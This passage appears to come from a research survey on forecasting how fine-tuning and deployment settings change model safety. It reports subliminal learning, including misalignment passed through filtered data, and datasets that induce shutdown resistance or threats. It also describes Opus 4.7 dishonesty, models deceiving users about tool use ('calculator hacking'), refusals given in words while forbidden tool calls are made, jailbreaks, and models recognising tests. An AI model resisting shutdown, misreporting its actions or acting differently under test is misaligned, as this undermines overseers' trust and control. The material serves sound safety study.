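The training runs all used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with one set of training settings per model, so the forecaster has never had to account for differences in settings. It would give the same probability to Guo and colleagues' two Llama runs on 100 Alpaca examples, although only one of them damaged refusal. Nobody has tested the forecaster on reinforcement learning, or on datasets as large as those developers use for full post-training.

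The bigger limitation for safety training is that the benchmark measures whether fine-tuning has induced new misbehaviour, rather than how much of an existing behaviour is left. The failure mode closest to lost refusal is harmful compliance, which means helping with clearly dangerous requests. But moderation filters blocked the questions about it for some models, and the main results pool all 16 failure modes, so they give little indication of how well the method works for harmful compliance.

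The threshold makes the mismatch worse. If fine-tuning on each of the six harmless datasets raises a model's harmful compliance by about 15 points, the benchmark treats that rise as normal drift, and another dataset with the same effect would not count as causing a failure. This works for testing whether a dataset is worse than harmless data, but benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal, and the benchmark subtracts that effect before any forecast is made. To forecast retention, a developer would have to refit the equation to refusal rates measured before and after fine-tuning, and predict the effects of the harmless datasets instead of using them to set the threshold.

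## Training data whose side effects readers do not expect

A person or a language model that reads a dataset can predict an effect only if something in the text points to it. Even the decomposed forecaster depends on GPT-5 detecting signs of a failure in the examples. Subliminal learning, which passed on the preferences for pandas and Reagan described earlier, can occur without such signs. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when training on lists of numbers made a model prefer a particular animal.

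### How numbers pass on a preference

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a researcher uses a system prompt to tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researcher asks the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discards any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats more frequently than it did before fine-tuning.

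According to Ye and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues made 22 datasets that worked this way. The datasets consisted of number sequences, code or written reasoning, and passed on preferences for animals and trees as well as misalignment. The misalignment matters most for safety training, because a developer who generates data with a misaligned model could pass the misalignment on even after deleting every example that looks bad.

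The transfer seems to depend mostly on a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that Schrodi and colleagues looked for the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. When they left these tokens out of the training, most of the transfer disappeared. Finding the positions requires running the teachers, so a reader with only the numbers could not pick them out.

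### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the student had to start from the same base model as the teacher. They explain this by what happens to the weights when one model imitates another. Here is a simplified version for a model with a single output.

Let θ₀ be the starting weights that both models share, and let Δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · Δ. One training step with learning rate η, which reduces half the squared difference, changes the student's weights by

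δ = η (g · Δ) g

The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to

Δ · δ = η (g · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student has different starting weights, its gradient differs from the teacher's, so the quantity is no longer a square and the step can equally move the student away from the trait.

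In the cat experiment, the teacher has a special prompt instead of changed weights, so the argument does not apply directly. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that the teacher's prompt has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. They also tried to transfer preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in both directions. The largest rise was 1.3 percentage points, and in four of the six cases the preference fell.

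Later work found weaker transfer between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in probability among those students.

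| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
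| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but having one makes it much larger and more common. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their general language ability, so transfer that strong may not occur in ordinary use.

A teacher can pass on its preference even when the student writes the training text. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student continue ordinary passages, removed any text that mentioned the animal, and trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of the transfer came through the probabilities of animal names. Those names never appeared in the text, so someone who read all of it would not have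 seen this signal.

### The same numbers can have opposite effects

Nief and colleagues found that the result also depends heavily on training settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and varied the system prompt and the rank of the LoRA matrices (r in the earlier formula). One prompt identified the model as Qwen and the other as ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of answers that named wolves. The original figure was 8.9%.

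| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The model fine-tuned with the ChatGPT prompt at rank 8 named wolves in either 97.9% or 0.9% of its answers, depending on one sentence at the start of the test. A forecast based only on the training data could not have been right both times, and the same is true of Guo and colleagues' two Llama runs on 100 Alpaca examples.

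Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it after full fine-tuning of a small Pythia model, so that label is probably too strong. Developers can't rely on either fine-tuning method to prevent it.

The student may also learn a slightly different trait from the teacher's. Models trained on the wolf numbers often chose wolverines, which a search for the word "wolf" can miscount. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures many pairs of traits and finds that a related trait sometimes increases more than the teacher's own. A developer who tested only for the expected trait could miss the larger change.

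### Predicting the effect without reading

Forecasts that use the models themselves may still work. Blank and colleagues extracted the vector that represents the teacher's trait and added it to the original model's activations. When this did not bring out the trait in the original model, students did not acquire it either. The test needs no fine-tuning, but it requires knowing which trait to look for.

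A developer who uses one model (the teacher) to write training data for another could start by testing the teacher for unwanted traits, which may take even less work than the steering test. In Tang and colleagues' number experiments, the steering test no longer had a detectable relationship with transfer once they accounted for how strongly the teacher itself expressed the preference. Testing the teacher would not catch everything. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, moving statements of the preference from the end to the start of the teacher's training documents left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced how much of the preference it passed on.

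Tang and colleagues also found a pattern that could help a developer who has already made some runs. They took 13 stages of a model's pretraining and used each as teacher and as student, which gave 169 combinations. The transfer was approximately

transfer from teacher i to student j ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

where aᵢ measures how well the teacher transmits the preference and bⱼ how readily the student acquires it. With a correction for how close together the two stages were, this explained 90% to 97% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. Like Jin and Ren's similar description of forgetting, the method needs results from earlier runs, and the numbers can change from one trait to another.

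A developer who has only the data and the student model can search for a system prompt that would explain the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that recovered a teacher's trait this way. The developer can also try activation injection, although it predicted only a small part of the preference for Reagan.

Shuffling the teacher's numbers is not a dependable substitute for forecasting the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers removed the effect in earlier studies. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, students from three Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and students from four OLMo models acquired 5% to 36%. Shuffling also leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the preference could survive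 it.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues released DSSE-1, a collection of 6,575 fine-tuning datasets with surprising side effects. The datasets consist of requests and answers, like normal fine-tuning data, rather than lists of numbers, which few developers use to fine-tune chatbots. Most contain 150 examples. An automated search found them, favouring ordinary-looking datasets whose effects language models failed to predict.

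Each dataset makes a model fine-tuned on it more likely to do one of eight things: recommend self-harm, suggest drink-driving, threaten the user, resist shutdown, act like someone from the nineteenth century, express distress when criticised, favour academic careers, or side with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. One dataset contains answers to everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

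To measure these effects, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset and asked it 75 to 96 questions about the target behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it showed the behaviour. A dataset qualified if its average score exceeded the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model and at least three answers scored above zero. Many of the effects are small. An average of 0.1 on 80 questions could mean that eight answers scored 1 and the other 72 scored 0.

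Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each participant judged eight of them, plus one with an obvious effect as an attention check. Four of the 25 participants failed the check, leaving 21 people and 168 predictions. Participants saw ten examples from each dataset, could open the rest, and had to choose one of the eight behaviours. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

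After the study, the team found that many datasets caused several of the behaviours, and accepted any of them as a correct answer. This raised the score for random guessing from 12.5% to 50%. The table gives scores under both rules.

| Forecaster | Any behaviour the dataset causes (%) | Intended behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 12.5 |
| 21 researchers | 63 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 57 |

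The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because when GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of these datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer, without reading anything, would have been right about 67% of the time and beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning made the model more willing to discuss shutdown, where the original gave disclaimers or stock refusals. The increase in resisting shutdown may therefore not reflect a real wish to avoid it.

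Guessing would give 12.5%, so the 57% suggests that the text contains useful clues. It is a poor guide to accuracy on other data because the researchers selected the 64 datasets to cover a range of difficulty, which they had measured partly by whether GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models could name the intended behaviour. If they chose equal numbers of datasets from each of the four possible results (zero, one, two or three models correct), the three models' average accuracy on this sample would have been 50% by design.

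Both people and models also had an easier task than a real developer would. They knew that every dataset had an effect, and they had a list that included it. In a harder test on the full collection, Claude Opus 4.8 had no list and could name up to four effects. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. For the rest, its best guess matched weakly or not at all.

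These results show that a careful reader can find no problem in a dataset that still has side effects when used for training. A second reader may not help much, because the human researchers' accuracy fell towards chance on the datasets that the language models most often misjudged. The search favoured datasets that models misjudge, so the results don't show that side effects are usually hard to predict.

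### Whether the effects appear again

The search used only Qwen3-1.7B, so the effects could have been specific to that model. To check, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 3 billion parameters) and three larger Qwen models (4, 8 and 14 billion) on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the target behaviour became significantly more common in all five models. The figure was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for drink-driving.

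This differs from subliminal learning through numbers, which is much weaker between different models. Like Chen and colleagues' results with weaker models, it supports testing the data on a small model first. But the small model would be least reliable for the datasets whose effects readers are also worst at predicting. The effect appeared in all five other models for 84% of datasets when three language models had predicted it correctly, but for only 53% when all three had failed to predict it.

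The 72% may also be too high. Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data alone pushed some behaviours above the original cut-off. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning. The experiment also began with datasets that had affected the small model, so it can't be used to estimate how often a large model would develop a problem that the small one did not.

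For DSSE-1.1, an extended collection with 18 behaviours, the team adopted a stricter rule. They fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and required a dataset's score to be at least three standard deviations above those models' average. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B again on each of 540 qualifying datasets. Only 66% passed the rule again, and only 75% exceeded even the original model's normal range.

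The effects still appear to be real, because the first and second scores had a correlation of 0.96 and the datasets that failed mostly had low scores to begin with. A dataset whose true effect is near the cut-off will pass on some runs and fail on others, so some of those that passed the first time did so by luck. Anyone who tests a forecaster on such a collection would do better to ask it for the size of the effect than for a pass or fail.

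False alarms are also hard to count. Among the datasets that reproduced their target behaviour, 96% also caused at least one of the other 17 behaviours, and they caused four on average. A forecaster that predicted one of these would be right, but a test that listed only the intended behaviour would count the prediction as a false alarm. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend treating the other behaviours as unknown rather than absent unless someone has measured them.

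### Business-skills training in Claude Opus 4.7

Surprising side effects also occur in commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. The company found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

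Anthropic included this in its own training despite having full access to the model and the training material, so this is not a case of a customer weakening a finished model. According to Ye and colleagues, the effect was discovered only after Opus 4.7 was in public use.

Removing the training made the model do worse on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The table shows its final balance at two settings for how much effort the model puts in.

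| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the worrying conduct it had seen in other recent models. But the new model fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, which Anthropic attributes to the missing training. Dropping the material on the basis of a forecast would have prevented some dishonesty but also weakened a skill the company wanted. Anthropic is now working on training that would improve business ability without the side effect.

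Opus 4.8 is also more honest on several other tests. In one, a model must trace a value through deliberately misleading code and will report the wrong answer if it cuts corners. Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never was. However, the two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic does not publish a comparison in which only the business training changes, so the size of that training's effect is unknown.

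Bluffing can help a negotiator, but its relevance here is easier to see in hindsight, and Anthropic does not specify which part of the training caused the problem. The system card discusses the case as an example of a training environment, which suggests that the model learned by acting and receiving rewards instead of by copying written answers. If so, a reader beforehand would have seen the tasks and scoring rules, but not the deals and messages the model would produce. Outsiders can't test a forecaster on the Opus 4.7 case because the material is not public.

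## Whether refusal in chat predicts refusal in other settings

A change of domain can make a model less likely to refuse, even when its weights stay the same. One increasingly common change is from chat to tool use. A chat model only writes text, while an agent can also make tool calls, which are structured commands that software carries out, such as sending an email or transferring money. Most safety tests still take place in chat, so a forecaster needs to know how well their results predict an agent's behavior.

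### The same request in chat and through a tool call

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request appeared as a plain chat question, as a request with tools available, and as a request with tools plus pressure or jailbreak wording. They used twenty fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls, such as one that entered "skip_approval" where a form required proof of approval. They recorded the tool calls but did not carry them out.

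The table covers 384 harmful requests for each of five open models. The figures for requests that a model did not refuse in chat are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call if refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call if not refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call under pressure if refused in chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 | 35 |
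| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Command-R-7B | 67 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

With ordinary wording, models made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The largest gap, 66%, comes from one model given prompts worded to pressure it. Across the five models, the rank correlation between chat refusal and unsafe calls is 0.10, so the chat refusal rate did not help predict which models would make more unsafe calls. For example, Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe calls as Llama on the requests each had refused.

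Chat refusals were a better predictor within each model. Every model made fewer unsafe tool calls on the requests it had refused in chat than on the others, and Llama made them about half as often. Some of the gap between the settings may come from wording, because only the tool versions of the requests name specific tools.

A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading. Command-R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) show why testers should also read what a model writes when it makes no call. They gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages. Mistral-7B used it for 7.8% of harmful requests, but 67.2% of its responses were harmful, because it usually answered without fetching anything. Across the seven models, about a third of the calls made for harmful requests came with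 a written refusal.

Larger commercial models also sometimes refuse a request in words but make the forbidden tool call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields. They found 219 such cases even when the system prompt stressed safety. Changing the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

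### What happens to the refusal signal

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues measured a refusal signal inside each model. They subtracted the average activations on benign chat prompts from the average on harmful ones to get a direction, much as one would compute a persona vector. The signal is how far the activations at the last token before the response lie along this direction.

With tools available, the average signal on harmful requests was weaker in four of the five models and almost unchanged in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Measuring the signal takes one pass through the model and no generated text. But that pass has to use the tool version of the request, so the evidence comes from the new setting rather than from chat.

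The researchers then reset the signal in each tool run to its value on the matching chat prompt. This reversed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. In Gemma it reversed 90%, though Gemma had made few unsafe calls. Most reversals happened because the model stopped calling tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

What the signal measures is also somewhat uncertain. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less in chat, and refusals fell in three models. But they rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. In those two models, the signal may reflect how harmful the request is more than whether the model will refuse it.

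### Refusals that fail later in a task

An agent can refuse at first and give in later. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated workplaces, with a language model playing the user and conversations averaging 14.7 turns. The simulated user might ask for a summary of a sales report, then for individual customers' records, and then claim that a manager had approved sending them outside the company. *BLINDSPOT* counted an outcome as unsafe if the agent carried out or enabled a prohibited action, regardless of what the agent wrote.

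| Model | Unsafe within one turn (%) | Unsafe by the end (%) | Refused at first (%) | Initial refusals that later failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 2 | 81 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 4 | 76 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 5 | 78 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 7 | 74 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 8 | 73 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 12 | 68 | 16 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 15 | 63 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 22 | 57 | 27 |
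| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 29 | 50 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 41 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 47 | 31 | 52 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 58 | 20 | 60 |

A one-turn test would have missed more than two-thirds of the unsafe outcomes for every model, but it would have ranked the models almost perfectly. The final rates lie close to a straight line:

unsafe by the end ≈ 4.7 + 3.0 × unsafe within one turn

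with a correlation of 0.99. The line comes from 13 models on one benchmark, so another set of tasks would need its own line. Both measurements also come from the same tools and scenarios, which is a much smaller change than moving from chat to tools.

The last column is less reliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper reports that 4% of adversarial conversations went from refusal to an unsafe action, but that only 2% ended in an unsafe action at all. The figures for three other models conflict in the same way.

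Some failures appear only when the simulated user can react. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 22% when the simulated user could see GPT-4o's replies and 11% when it could not, so a fixed list of test prompts would have missed half of the unsafe outcomes. GPT-4o also failed on 23% of combinations of task and attack in a single run, and on 51% at least once in ten runs. If every combination were equally risky, ten runs would have exposed failures in about 93% of them, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks and attacks.

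### Agents for professional work

An agent for a particular profession surrounds a model with instructions, tools and software, together known as a harness. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tests four GPT models in five harnesses for chemistry and biology. It uses 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful, sent first directly and then with PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites each request after seeing the model's reply. The table shows how much the harnesses changed attack success, in percentage points, compared with the same model on its own.

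| Model | Direct requests, lowest to highest change | PAIR, lowest to highest change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 | −20 to +20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 | +36 to +58 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 to +18 | +18 to +56 |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 to 0 | +6 to +28 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful help for 2% of direct requests on its own, 2% in a harness called STELLA, and 72% in another called DrugAgent. Testing the finished agent only with direct requests isn't enough either. No harness made GPT-6-Luna less safe on those requests, but the success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak attack, rose from 2% to as much as 30%. DrugAgent caused the largest rise in harmful help on direct requests for the first three models in the table, but the smallest rise under PAIR for the last three.

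Some of the increase may reflect ability, since a harness could help a model produce chemistry it would otherwise have got wrong. The sample is also small, with only 50 requests, so each request counts for two percentage points. Neither the added ability nor the small sample could plausibly explain a rise of 70 points.

### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data

Researchers in transfer learning have their own methods for forecasting performance in a new setting. LEEP and LogME require correct labels for the new data, but other methods use only the model's outputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC). It starts with labelled examples from the old setting and finds a threshold t for the model's confidence s(x) such that

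share of old examples with s(x) < t = error rate on old examples

The forecast for the new setting is then

error rate on new examples ≈ share of new examples with s(x) < t

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of the old examples wrong, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of all the old examples. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25% of the new examples, ATC forecasts an error rate of 25% on the new examples. On image and text classification, ATC's forecasts were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

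Another method compares models with one another. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, took pairs of image classifiers and measured how often both gave the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that agreement in the old and new settings often follows a line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement in new setting) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(agreement in old setting) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the normal curve used earlier for unsafe advice. When this line fits well, accuracy follows nearly the same line, so a developer can estimate a and b from agreement and apply them to the known accuracy in the old setting to predict accuracy in the new one. For a remade version of CIFAR-10, a = 0.857 and b = −0.205, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original should reach about 81% on the remade version.

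The line fitted well on six of the eight datasets in the main test. It fitted poorly on cancer-tissue images from new hospitals and on wildlife photographs. Accuracy did not follow a line on those two datasets either, so a developer can check, without labels, whether to trust the forecast. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) finds the same pattern for language models fine-tuned to answer questions.

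To forecast refusal with ATC, a developer would need a confidence score for the choice between refusing and acting, and a threshold that means the same thing in both settings. The refusal signal is an obvious candidate for the score, but the results for tool calls are discouraging. The signal weakened in four models, so ATC would probably have forecast more failures with tools than in chat for all four. Of the four, only Qwen failed more often with tools, making unsafe calls for 54% of harmful requests after failing to refuse 25% in chat. Gemma's rates were 37% in chat and 17% with tools, and Mistral and Command-R also had lower rates with tools, partly because the models often made no call.

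The agreement method would require running several models on requests from both settings, with "refuse" and "act" as the possible answers. However, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise even when models are consistently wrong. This could happen if several models had all learned to obey any request that names a tool.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method, including these two, can estimate accuracy in every new setting without assumptions about what has changed. For example, a request for patient records may be legitimate in one hospital and forbidden in another with the same software. The requests look identical, so the model's confidence and its agreement with other models would be the same in both hospitals, even though the correct response differs. Collecting more unlabelled requests would not help, as *The Label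 Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows for a related problem.

A change of language may be easier, if the correct answers stay the same. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates how likely a model's answer is to be correct and tests the estimates on mathematics problems in groups of languages not used for calibration. The estimates had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for the model's own token probabilities. But a model's refusals may vary more between languages than its arithmetic does.

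Most safety tests have labels, because the testers write the harmful requests themselves and can count how often the model refuses them. But these tests lack requests and settings that resemble real use.

### Simulating the deployment

OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour by replaying real conversations, which is now part of its safety review before a release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take de-identified ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving the user about tool use.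 The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release, which the researchers then check by running the same grader on real conversations.

They tested this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For types of disallowed content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some misbehaviours are far more common than others, so simply repeating the previous model's rates could also have produced a high correlation.

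For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer can't know beforehand whether a misbehaviour's rate will change that much.

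The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the software, the older conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. Like the chemistry results, this suggests a test should reproduce the software around the model as closely as possible.

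Realistic tests are hardest to build for agents, because their tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses in internal coding tasks. When the simulator had no extra information, a judge model mistook its simulated runs for real ones only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

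Realistic conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When GPT-5.2 classified runs as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests only slightly more often than real ones.

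A developer without ChatGPT's records could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Neither source reliably reveals rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

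The simulation can only be run on a finished model, so it can prevent a bad release but not a wasted fine-tuning run. A company could replay its customers' conversations through both the original and the fine-tuned model.

### Which measurements carry over

Chat results are most useful for ranking models, provided both tests measure the same kind of behaviour. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on chat jailbreaks and on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. After they adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, the rank correlation between the two was 0.72, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the companies that made the models. The chat results had no clear relationship with resistance to instructions hidden in tool outputs (0.21) or with the ability to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents (−0.11).

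The correlation of 0.72 is a better guide than the 0.10 from Gupta and colleagues' five models, but it may overstate the correlation for refusal alone. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the 0.72 excludes models that could not complete the tool-use test.

A model that often refuses harmless requests in everyday chat is no more likely than other models to refuse harmful ones. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

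Refusal in chat and refusal in tool use share some causes. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, three of the resulting models made fewer tool calls for harmful requests and still used the tool for harmless ones. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models still made some harmful calls. So if chat refusal falls after fine-tuning, a developer has some reason to expect more unsafe tool calls, but stable chat refusal is weak evidence that the agent is still safe.

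None of these chat measurements gives a usable estimate of the rate of harm in the new setting. Even a one-turn test with the real tools, system prompt and harness gives a better estimate than a long test in chat. If earlier models have gone through both short and long versions of the test, a developer can use their results to scale up the one-turn result.
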